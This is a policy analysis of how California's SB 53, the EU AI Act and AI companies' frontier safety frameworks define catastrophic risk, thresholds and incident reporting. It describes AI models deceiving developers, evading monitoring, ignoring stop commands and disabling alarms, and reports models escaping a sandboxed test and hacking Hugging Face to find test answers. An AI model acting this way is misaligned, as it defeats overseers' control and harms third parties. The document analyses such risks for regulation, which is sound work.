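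The compliance framework also has a tiered system for measuring a model's capabilities against these risks. The announcement doesn't give the threshold for each tier or mention the figure of 50 casualties, so it's unclear how closely the tiers follow the legal definition.

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with "a frontier AI framework", and Anthropic has named the compliance framework, one of its two documents, as that framework. On that reading, state law requires the company to follow CB-1 and CB-2 only if the compliance framework repeats them.

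Anthropic's reading seems more natural than the alternative, since the act requires a company to comply with one framework, not with every safety policy it publishes. A regulator could object that the act defines a frontier AI framework by its content, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. A policy for preventing weapons comparable to COVID-19 fits that description whatever its title. But the regulator's reading would discourage companies from promising more than the law requires.

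The two meanings of "catastrophic" could confuse readers. Williams and Freund observe in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the GovAI research blog, that Anthropic's Risk Reports contain broadly the same information as the summaries that SB 53 requires developers to send the state. Suppose a company says publicly that its model poses a low catastrophic risk, meaning that the model is unlikely to destabilise the world. A reader who knows the statute might conclude that an attack with 51 casualties is also unlikely. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith, so a company that uses "catastrophic" in its own sense has good reason to define it.

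Anthropic recommended the statutory definition to Congress in June 2026. The company seems to regard 50 casualties as a sensible threshold for requiring disclosure, but not as a guide to which dangers it should work on first. That position is consistent as long as the company also works on smaller disasters.

### OpenAI's copy of the legal figure

OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026. The document serves as both its frontier AI framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's Code. It uses the term "systemic risk" for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks.

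OpenAI copied much of California's wording. Its definition covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to a single incident with "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion in lost or damaged property. But it leaves out serious injuries, which California counts. An attack that kills ten people and badly injures 300 is far above California's figure but below OpenAI's.

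This is probably loose drafting rather than an attempt to narrow the law. OpenAI gives its figure only as an example of what its definition includes, and the introduction refers to catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them. But the employees who apply the framework may remember the number of deaths more easily than the cross-reference to SB 53.

OpenAI also left California's three kinds of conduct out of that sentence, so it is broader than the statute and, read alone, would cover the wrong dosing tables that killed 200 hospital patients. But OpenAI then limits the framework to the EU's four specified risks, none of which covers a dosing error. It puts murder, assault, extortion and theft by an autonomous model under loss of control, which is a sensible way to fit California's list into the EU's.

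The figure of 50 doesn't appear in the tiers, which describe what a model can do and often whom it can help:

| | Weapons | Cyber offence |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | Help comparable to public resources, or material help with known methods of attack |
| Tier 2 | Meaningful help for novices to create known biological or chemical threats | Substantial help for small organisations to scale up attacks |
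| Tier 3 | Help for experts to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or a model that makes a biological threat by itself | Attacks on well-defended targets with no human involvement beyond a goal |

The novice in the second weapons tier has a basic relevant technical background, and the baseline is still the tools of 2021. This tier is essentially the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries. OpenAI's new document uses a harm figure dozens of times lower, but the threshold hasn't changed. If the company had derived the capability threshold from the harm, as Koessler and colleagues propose, a much lower harm figure would normally have produced a lower threshold.

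OpenAI could reply that the old threshold was already low enough, because a novice who can make a known biological weapon might kill 60 people or 6,000. That is plausible for novices but less convincing for a skilled team that uses a model to make a known weapon much faster. The help is more than minor, so the model doesn't fit tier 1, but the team aren't novices and the weapon isn't new. In the earlier invented example, such teams added five times as much risk as novices.

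OpenAI writes that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but its framework contains no estimate that connects a tier to 50 deaths. The company decides whether a model has reached a tier by a "holistic judgment" of the evidence, after running tests with cutoff scores set in advance. It treats the abilities it finds in testing as a minimum, since users may later draw out more. It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule this out.

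OpenAI still uses its voluntary Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently. The framework also doesn't depend on the legal compute thresholds, so it could cover a dangerous model that was trained with less than 10^26 operations and is therefore outside California's duties on frontier models.

### Google's single framework

Google updated its existing policy in April 2026 instead of writing a second one. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's team, tentatively welcomes this, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI did not need to separate compliance from their main policies. An advantage of a single document is that employees use the same thresholds the company presents to regulators. But it may also encourage vagueness, since a company that has to comply with every sentence has reason to write less precisely.

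Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) doesn't mention California's definition of catastrophic risk or give any number of casualties. Its critical capability levels mark the point at which a model may pose a heightened risk of "severe" harm. Version 3.1 added lower levels, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is "significant but not severe".

For weapons, both levels cover help to actors with low to medium resources, and they differ mainly in the size of the harm. Google doesn't explain where "significant" ends and "severe" begins, which the GovAI commentary also criticizes. If "significant" starts at around 50 casualties, the new, lower level closes most of the gap between the framework and SB 53. That level refers to a "material risk" of attacks, which resembles the statute's "foreseeable and material risk", so Google may have had the law in mind.

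The size of the harm affects what Google has to do. A nerve agent that could kill 60 people in a station might reach only the lower level, for which Google promises a proportionate response. At the higher level, Google must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

Google's baseline fits California's definition unusually well. In a footnote, the company says it measures the added harm from misuse against a world without generative AI. SB 53's exclusion for public information doesn't cover information that people can get only from another foundation model. A recipe that every free chatbot supplies, but no other public source does, would therefore count as uplift under Google's framework and remain within California's definition.

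The cyber threshold, by contrast, does not specify an actor. A model reaches it by helping with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. The threshold therefore covers help to experts as well as amateurs, but evaluators must decide whom to recruit for a trial.

### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Meta, xAI and other companies published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the nonprofit grades AI companies. The institute found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority over decisions.

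Meta's 2025 approach is closer to SB 53 than Meta's strict phrase "uniquely enable" suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes three risk levels in Meta's approach. Meta may release a model that gives no significant uplift. It must not release one that gives significant uplift, even if the model can't yet uniquely enable a catastrophe. At the most dangerous level, it must stop development. The middle level resembles the statute's "materially contribute", because a model can reach it without being the only way to carry out an attack.

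The joining clause would allow both Microsoft's qualitative thresholds and xAI's benchmark scores from 2025, without requiring either company to show how its thresholds correspond to a risk of 50 casualties.

### One document for both laws

METR has drafted a template for companies that want a single text for California and Europe. The November version of its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) marks which passages derive from the EU's Code or the AI Act, which from SB 53, and which from neither. The last group includes examples of methods and best practices, which the Code also expects signatories to follow.

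The template shows that starting from the European text and adding California's requirements is easier than doing the reverse. The EU's four specified risks provide the structure, because a company that assesses them covers most of the conduct in SB 53. METR added a section on reports about internal use, which matches the summaries California requires. It also cited SB 53's clause on incorporating standards and best practices in a footnote.

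In the August version, METR included a sample tier for cyberattacks. A model reaches this tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would need security that stops most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the company would have to check the identity of customers who want to use the model's advanced hacking abilities. METR warns that these safeguards may not be enough and notes that the Code doesn't prescribe the tier.

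An evaluator can measure performance on an eight-hour challenge, but the tier doesn't specify a number of casualties or dollars. A company could link the two in a few sentences. With the invented figures used earlier, it might write: "At this tier, we estimate that the model raises a novice's chance of a successful attack from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. We assume 1,000 attempts a year and that one success in five causes more than 50 casualties. The model would then add about one such attack every 56 years."

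Outsiders could then dispute the figure of a thousand attempts, or argue that one attack every 56 years is too many. California doesn't require such a passage. The nearest requirement in Europe is the justification under Measure 4.1, which may use words instead of numbers.

### Where the thresholds and the laws don't match

In some mismatches, a developer has no threshold for a danger that the law covers. In others, the developer only uses different words or promises more than the law requires.

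| Mismatch | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's harm figure is far above 50 deaths | Legal gap if no threshold in the compliance document catches smaller harms | Mostly a difference of words, since the EU has no figure |
| The developer counts deaths but not serious injuries | Probably a difference of words | Difference of words |
| The developer covers cyberattacks that a person directs | No gap, because the developer goes further than the definition | No gap, because the Code requires it |
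| The developer has no tiers for manipulation | No gap, because the definition leaves manipulation out | Legal gap |
| The developer has no threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons | Legal gap, clearest for radiological weapons | Legal gap |
| The developer's thresholds for control failures apply only to very capable models | Legal gap for accidents involving weaker models | Smaller gap, since one accident may not be a systemic risk |

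Setting a high harm threshold in a voluntary policy does not by itself violate the law. Anthropic can reserve CB-2 for weapons comparable to COVID-19 and still comply with SB 53 if its compliance framework has a lower tier. If a company used the same high threshold in both documents, its compliance framework would leave out some harms the law covers.

The compliance documents of Anthropic and OpenAI cover cyber offence, as does Google's framework, although an attack closely supervised by a person usually falls outside California's definition of catastrophic risk. If one of these companies promised to block requests for attack code and then didn't, it would have broken a promise in its framework. But the act defines a framework as protocols for catastrophic risks, so the company could argue that a promise about supervised hacking was never legally part of it. A regulator could reply that the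 company published the whole document as its framework, and that the same filter also protects against unsupervised attacks. The second point is strong, because most safeguards can't detect in advance how closely a person will supervise the model.

OpenAI's treatment of manipulation may not satisfy the Code, which requires tiers for all four specified risks. The company calls its approach exploratory and gives no tiers in the public summary of its European framework, though the full version may contain them. It argues that monitoring after release is a better defence against influence campaigns than testing before release. That may be right, since a campaign's effect depends on its audience and the accounts that spread it as well as on the text, but the Code still requires tiers. Google has one exploratory threshold, for a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs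 and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

OpenAI names nuclear and radiological weapons as a risk, but its tiers for models that help people cause harm cover only chemical and biological threats or new agents. The company explains that much of the knowledge needed for a nuclear weapon is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. This explanation works well for a nuclear bomb but much less well for a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives and needs no fissile material. A dirty bomb might kill few people but contaminate a business district badly enough to cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

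OpenAI promises more research on both threats. SB 53 requires a company only to describe how it approaches thresholds, so an honest account of unfinished work may satisfy the clause. But evaluators still have no defined level at which to issue a warning. Google's weapons threshold covers all four kinds of weapon, although it is less specific about each.

Thresholds for control failures are difficult to define because there is no novice or expert to describe, so the companies describe the model's abilities and sometimes the setting in which it works. OpenAI's second tier for loss of control combines expert-level work on long tasks with reliable evasion of monitoring. Google's tracked level applies when the company can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. Anthropic's voluntary threshold covers systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and could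 plausibly carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

These thresholds suit a model that can outwit its developer, but a much less capable model could cause 50 casualties. Suppose an agent of average ability runs a chemical plant's controls. To meet a production target, it disables an alarm that its user has told it to leave on, and a leak seriously injures 60 workers. The agent has evaded its user's control, so the risk could meet California's definition if the developer could have foreseen it. Yet the agent may be far below OpenAI's second tier, and the accident wouldn't noticeably change the odds of a global catastrophe. A threshold based on both a model's intelligence and the equipment it controls would catch more of these cases. Anthropic's threshold already considers access, but for a much larger harm.

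### Changing a framework

SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act doesn't define a material change, but a change that determines whether the next model needs safeguards would surely qualify.

Nobody has to approve the change. The same rule applies whether the new threshold is stricter or looser, and the act sets no standard for the justification. A company risks a civil penalty if it breaks its own framework, but apparently not if it first loosens the framework and explains why.

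The 30 days could also hide a threshold change when a company releases a model. Suppose that on March 1 a company raises its weapons threshold from a score of 40 to 60. On March 5 it releases a model that scored 50, and on March 31 it publishes the new framework. The release report has to summarise the assessment, so readers might see the score of 50 in early March and compare it with the old threshold of 40. A regulator could argue that the published version still applied on March 5, because the act requires a company to publish the framework it complies with. But the 30-day rule implies that a new version can take effect before the public sees it.

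Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A company might reasonably hide the details of a biological test, but if it also hid the passing score, outsiders couldn't tell whether a later version of the document had made the test easier to pass.

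OpenAI follows the 30-day rule closely and promises a public changelog with reasons for material updates. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and the board of its Irish subsidiary oversee those updates. Google commits to reviewing its framework every year, and sooner if it has reason to doubt that the framework is adequate or that Google is following it. The framework doesn't mention the 30-day rule, but the rule still applies.

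Anthropic publishes each new version of its voluntary policy on or before the day it takes effect, which is earlier than the law requires. The board first approves the version in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If SB 53 covers only the compliance framework, the act did not require Anthropic to justify the five versions of its voluntary policy that took effect between February and July 2026. The company still published a changelog, although its entry on the new weapons threshold was very brief.

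### When rivals have weaker safeguards

SB 53 doesn't forbid a company from loosening its framework because its competitors have loosened theirs. The company would have to publish a justification, but it could cite its competitors' changes as that justification. The act also requires each framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If most of the industry relaxed its practices, that consensus could weaken too, though the standards might not.

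The definition of catastrophic risk gives a company less room to adjust its thresholds. Fifty-one casualties are just as serious if another company's model could have helped to cause them, and the exclusion for public information doesn't cover information from other foundation models. A rival's release is therefore a poor reason to move the threshold that identifies a catastrophic risk. It is a somewhat better reason to change the safeguards, since withholding a model prevents few attacks if attackers can already use another one.

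Under Google's framework, a rival's model doesn't change the critical capability levels, but it can affect whether Google accepts the risk once its own model has reached one. Google may consider whether another public model is equally capable and has weaker protections, because releasing its own would then be less likely to increase the risk materially. It may also accept weaker security for a model's weights if that security at least matches what others apply to similar models.

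Anthropic's policy has changed more on this point. As Williams and Freund recount, the 2023 version allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer's work was likely to cause imminent global catastrophe. The second version extended this to cases in which another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also have pressed the US government to regulate. Until 2026, the company started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if others were careless. It now starts from weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them if others do or if it has a clear lead.

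The present policy details that promise. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon develop a model capable of automating AI research, it will delay its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs. For any model, if a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a comparable or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay a release. Its existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons don't depend on competitors.

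Williams and Freund were mostly negative about the change at first but became more positive. They report Anthropic's argument that the old promise to pause gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could badly hurt the company. A company that can go ahead anyway has less reason to hide the danger. Williams and Freund largely agree with this justification, but they still worry that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their commitments without adding the same public reporting.

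OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no clause about competitors' safeguards. It states that the company won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI decides which levels are acceptable and could take other models into account in doing so.

Comparisons with rivals can also become circular. Suppose two companies each have a model that would add one large attack every 50 years if it were the only one available. Each could point to the other's model and conclude that its own adds almost nothing, but the public would still face the attack. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge a significant absolute risk, which would at least let people know about the risk. The first company to reach a new level of danger can't use this argument, because no comparable model exists yet. Its decision about safeguards therefore affects what every later company can claim.

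## What can be enforced, before and after harm

A company that loosens its safeguards because its rivals have done so may make an attack more likely without breaking SB 53. The act's penalty section, in AGORA's copy, makes a large frontier developer liable for four things:

- failing to publish, or send to the state, a compliant version of a document the act requires;
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk or its compliance with its framework;
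- failing to report a critical safety incident;
- failing to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

Creating a catastrophic risk isn't one of the four violations. Suppose a company finds that its new model could well help someone kill more than 50 people, publishes the finding accurately, and releases the model, as its framework allows in such a case. It has probably committed none of the four. A regulator could object that such a framework doesn't really mitigate the risk, but the act doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough. Now suppose a second company has a much safer model, promises in its framework to run a filter on it, and forgets to switch the filter on. That company has broken the law even if nobody was ever in danger.

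The legislature's figure of 50 casualties therefore determines which risks a framework must cover, while the company's own thresholds and promises bind it. The act comes closest to a general duty of care in its opening findings, which state that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services repeats that sentence in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, its page on what developers must submit. But the sentence is only a finding, and the penalty section doesn't mention it.

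### The price of a violation

Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the late amendments. Only companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue are liable, so the penalty for one violation is always less than 0.2% of a company's yearly revenue.

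The act doesn't specify how to count violations. If a developer promises in its framework to run a filter on all biology questions and the filter is off for 100 days, a court could find one violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million, or one violation for each day, with penalties of up to $100 million in total.

Smaller frontier developers have duties but face no penalties for breaching them. If one failed to report an incident or misled the public about catastrophic risk, the state would have to use another law against it.

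Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, cannot, and neither can the family of someone who died in an attack. The family could still sue the developer for negligence, because the act leaves rights under other laws intact.

The good-faith defence covers only statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. It protects a company that relied on competent tests when it said its model gives novices little help, even if those tests later prove wrong. It does not protect a company that honestly forgets to run a test it promised, though the court might set a small penalty.

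Enforcement also requires someone to notice the violation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, argues that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The act protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General. Legislators removed contractors from that protection in the late amendments, although contractors help test models and rate their answers.

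### Whether vague thresholds pay

Suppose two companies run the same trial on equally capable models. Novices without a model complete 10% of the laboratory tasks, and novices with one complete 22%. In its framework, the first company promises extra filters whenever a model doubles the novices' success rate, while the second promises "appropriate safeguards" when a model gives "meaningful help". Both release their models without extra filters.

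The first company has taken on a larger legal risk by being clear, because the Attorney General could prove its violation from a table of results. To prove a violation by the second company, the state would need experts to testify that 12 percentage points is meaningful, and the company would find experts who disagree.

Legislators accepted some of this when they wrote the bill. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill sets no standards for developers' disclosures and only requires them to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risk.

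One could reply that publishing a vague enough framework is itself a violation, because such a framework doesn't comply with the act. The act's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", and the act requires courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes. This argument would probably work against a framework with no thresholds at all. It would be much harder to use against the phrase "meaningful help", since the leading developers use similar phrases and a court could treat them as normal practice.

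Another reply is that vague wording is risky for the company too, because a court will eventually decide what it means. A judge might find 12 points meaningful, and the second company can't rule that out. Its lawyers might therefore prefer a numerical threshold, but they would have a reason to choose one that the company's next few models won't reach.

Vague thresholds also don't excuse false claims about results. The second company must summarise its assessments when it releases its model. If it writes that novices did no better with the model, that statement is false however "meaningful" is defined. This does more to keep the public accurately informed about the model than to protect people from harm it might cause.

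The best defence of SB 53 is that legislators didn't know enough in 2025 to set the thresholds themselves. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the act, presents it as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Companies design their risk management and disclose the reasons for it, and government bodies check their claims. According to the report, California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks must be. But the act doesn't expressly give any agency the power to decide this, so the answer may have to come from court cases or a new bill. One modest improvement would be to require frameworks to be exact enough for an outsider with the test results to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

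### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

A public dispute over vague wording arose within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which chief executive Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking that framework and therefore the law.

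The complaint concerned safeguards against the model itself, such as measures to stop it deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring these for any model at the High level for cybersecurity, and said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model. It had also concluded from tests and internal expert judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

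That conclusion was hard to check. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests while it developed better ones. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, disputed the claim of ambiguity, saying the documents seemed clear to him.

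If the framework required the safeguards for every High model, OpenAI's honest belief in another reading would not excuse the violation, because the good-faith defence covers only statements. The defence could protect OpenAI's public claim that it had complied. If OpenAI's clarification changed the framework, the 30-day rule for modified frameworks would have applied. A regulator might also ask whether a company may use the document announcing a release to settle what its own safety rule means.

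The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The office doesn't appear to have brought a case over the complaint. A similar complaint today would have to be based on a different document, because in May OpenAI named its Frontier Governance Framework as its document for complying with SB 53.

The dispute was about the conditions OpenAI had written for its own safeguards, so nobody needed to estimate whether GPT-5.3-Codex could hurt 50 people. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law lets a company choose and change its own plan, and requires only that the company follow the plan and be honest about it.

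### Four kinds of critical safety incident

After something has gone wrong, a frontier developer must decide whether it is one of the four events the act calls critical safety incidents.

| Event | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | "Harm", with no amount given |
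| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | None, but the behaviour must show materially increased catastrophic risk |

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

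The row on deception also has an exception for tests. If a model deceives evaluators in a scenario they set up to test for deception, that isn't an incident, but the same behaviour during ordinary internal work can be one.

The theft of a model's weights isn't reportable until someone is hurt, because late amendments narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a frontier model and used them quietly for a year, the developer might have no incident to report. The whistleblower chapter has a broader definition, which includes weight thefts that cause only property damage and covers foundation models of any size. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it doesn't change what the company has to report.

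### Ten deaths with a model's help

Suppose an attacker uses a frontier model's expert-level help to make a nerve agent and releases it on a train, killing ten people and injuring nobody else. The developer hasn't lost control of the model, which did what its user wanted. Nobody stole the weights, and the model didn't deceive the company, so the deaths are reportable only if they are harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".

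On the narrow reading, a catastrophic risk materialises only when harm above the legal figures happens, because the risk is defined as a risk of harm on that scale. People don't normally say that the risk of a house burning down has materialised when a fire destroys one curtain. The rest of the list supports this reading, because legislators wrote "death or bodily injury" where they wanted a single injury to be enough.

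On the broad reading, the catastrophic risk existed before the attack, because the train could have been full. The attack made that risk real, and the ten deaths are harm that resulted from it. The act requires only "harm" here and gives no number. According to the act's findings, timely reports are meant to tell the authorities about "ongoing and emerging risks", and an attack that narrowly missed killing 60 people seems a good example.

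The narrow reading fits the words better, but it could delay an urgent warning. Suppose the attacker is still free and has enough nerve agent for another train. The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, so on the narrow reading the developer has no duty under the act to warn anyone until more people are hurt. On the broad reading, it would have to warn the police within a day.

The broad reading is harder to apply because the company would have to work out within 15 days what it could have foreseen before the attack. A lawyer could also describe the same risk in several ways. "The risk of an attack on this train" might never have threatened more than 40 people, whereas "the risk that this model helps people make nerve agents" could threaten thousands. On the narrow reading, the company only has to count the deaths, although the number may rise as patients die in hospital.

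A developer that isn't sure whether it must report an incident has good reason to do so. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so an unnecessary report should cause little embarrassment, while failing to send a necessary one can cost up to $1 million. Members of the public can also report incidents, but they would rarely know that a model had been involved.

### One injury after a loss of control

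The rule for loss of control is much stricter, because one bodily injury is enough to require a report, even if it isn't serious. Suppose an agent built on a frontier model runs the robots in a warehouse, ignores a command to stop, and breaks a worker's wrist. If this counts as loss of control, the developer has to report it within 15 days, though the ten deaths on the train may not have to be reported at all.

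There is a reasonable case for treating the two incidents differently. If a model ignores a stop command once, every copy may have the same fault, so an early report of a broken wrist could prevent something much worse. But every user can also ask for the expert help the attacker received, so the deaths on the train are the same kind of warning. The committee's analysis of the late amendments doesn't include the legislators' reasons for the difference.

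The act doesn't define "loss of control" either. The warehouse's owner might call the injury a loss of control, while the developer might call it an ordinary software fault. Settling the disagreement would depend largely on records of what the agent did, but the required report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened and whether it involved internal use. LaRoche (2026) argues in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require reports without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted documents for five years, but this doesn't cover the logs that would show why the robot didn't stop.

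### Serious incidents in the EU

The EU AI Act would treat the train and the warehouse the other way round. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
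- serious harm to property or the environment.

Ten deaths plainly meet the definition if the model's help led to them at least indirectly, and so would one. The definition covers an "incident", which is broader than a malfunction, so it could apply even though a developer might argue that nothing malfunctioned when the model answered the attacker's questions. The broken wrist probably isn't serious harm to health, so the EU might not require a report on it even though California does.

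The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. Signatories to the Code of Practice accept fixed deadlines for the first report, counted from when they learn that their model was involved:

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
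| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The signatory then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These deadlines depend on the kind of harm, whereas California has one deadline for nearly all incidents and an emergency rule for imminent danger.

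The European definition will produce many more reports about deaths than California's, and far fewer disputes about whether a report was required. It may also make some important reports harder to find among less important ones, the problem Bommasani and colleagues warned about. California's system risks giving officials almost no reports to review.

### Supervisors and auditors outside California

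New York's RAISE Act lists nearly the same incidents as California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report one. The short deadline makes the ambiguity about the ten deaths a bigger problem, since a company would have three days to decide what it could have foreseen. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a company that keeps breaking its framework could face larger fines than in California.

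New York also has a specialised supervisor, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the agency that oversees banks and insurers. California divides the work between an emergency agency, which receives the reports, and the Attorney General, who can sue. Staff who read several companies' frameworks every year may be better at noticing an unusually high threshold. But they would still need a legal ground for objecting to it, and New York followed California in letting each developer choose its own thresholds.

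Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, and the hard part will be deciding what auditors check a company against. The Illinois act sets no passing score for a model and follows California in leaving the thresholds to developers, so in practice auditors will mostly check a company against its own framework. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it promised and switched on every filter, but would still have no authority to decide that the threshold should have been lower.

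An audit would still be useful. It might have caught a forgotten filter or settled whether OpenAI had the safeguards it promised for GPT-5.3-Codex. It could also discourage vague wording, because an honest auditor who can't tell whether a company kept a promise should report that. But companies pay their auditors, and an auditor known for such findings may lose clients to a more lenient competitor.

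The EU's AI Office has the widest powers. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The July 2026 Digital Omnibus delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems but left this date in place. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to make those models comply with the Act.

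The legal ground for a fine also differs. The AI Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so the Commission could fine a company that followed its own framework if the framework's tiers were set too high to cover a serious risk. The Commission would have to show that the mitigation was inadequate, which is difficult without a legal figure for acceptable risk. California's law includes a precise harm figure, but it has no rule against exceeding that figure for the Attorney General to enforce.

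### The Hugging Face hack

The clearest test of California's incident rules so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions, according to the public broadcaster KQED.

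This was an autonomous cyberattack by models that had escaped their developer's control, so it matched two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. But at a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

The list of incidents explains why. OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody was injured. The attackers accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face, which falls far short of $1 billion in damage. Snow's answer fits the narrow reading of "materialization", but the broad reading could give the same result if the hack never threatened catastrophic harm.

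The rule on deception is a closer fit, because the models got round the controls that kept them off the internet, and the test was designed to draw out hacking ability rather than deception. But finding a security flaw and using stolen credentials doesn't necessarily involve deceiving the developer. To make the hack reportable, a regulator would have to show that the models misled OpenAI and that this revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

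OpenAI itself disclosed the hack on July 21. A month later, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its proposal would require developers to watch for serious incidents while models are still in training or testing, and would define an incident as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The company also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, according to Fortune (2026).

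OpenAI's proposed definition doesn't require casualties, financial losses or an attacker, so it would have covered the Hugging Face hack on the first day. It would not cover a model that broke only its own developer's controls, because the conduct must affect a third party. According to Constantin, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days after OpenAI did, so the gap in the law affected more than one company.

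SB 53 may still apply to the hack because it requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. If OpenAI promised a particular kind of isolation or monitoring in its framework and didn't provide it, that would be a violation whether or not the hack was a reportable incident. According to Constantin, Politico reported that the hack fell outside the law's enforcement rules as well as its disclosure rules. That seems right for the hack itself, but not for a failure to keep such a promise.

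### Lawsuits under older laws

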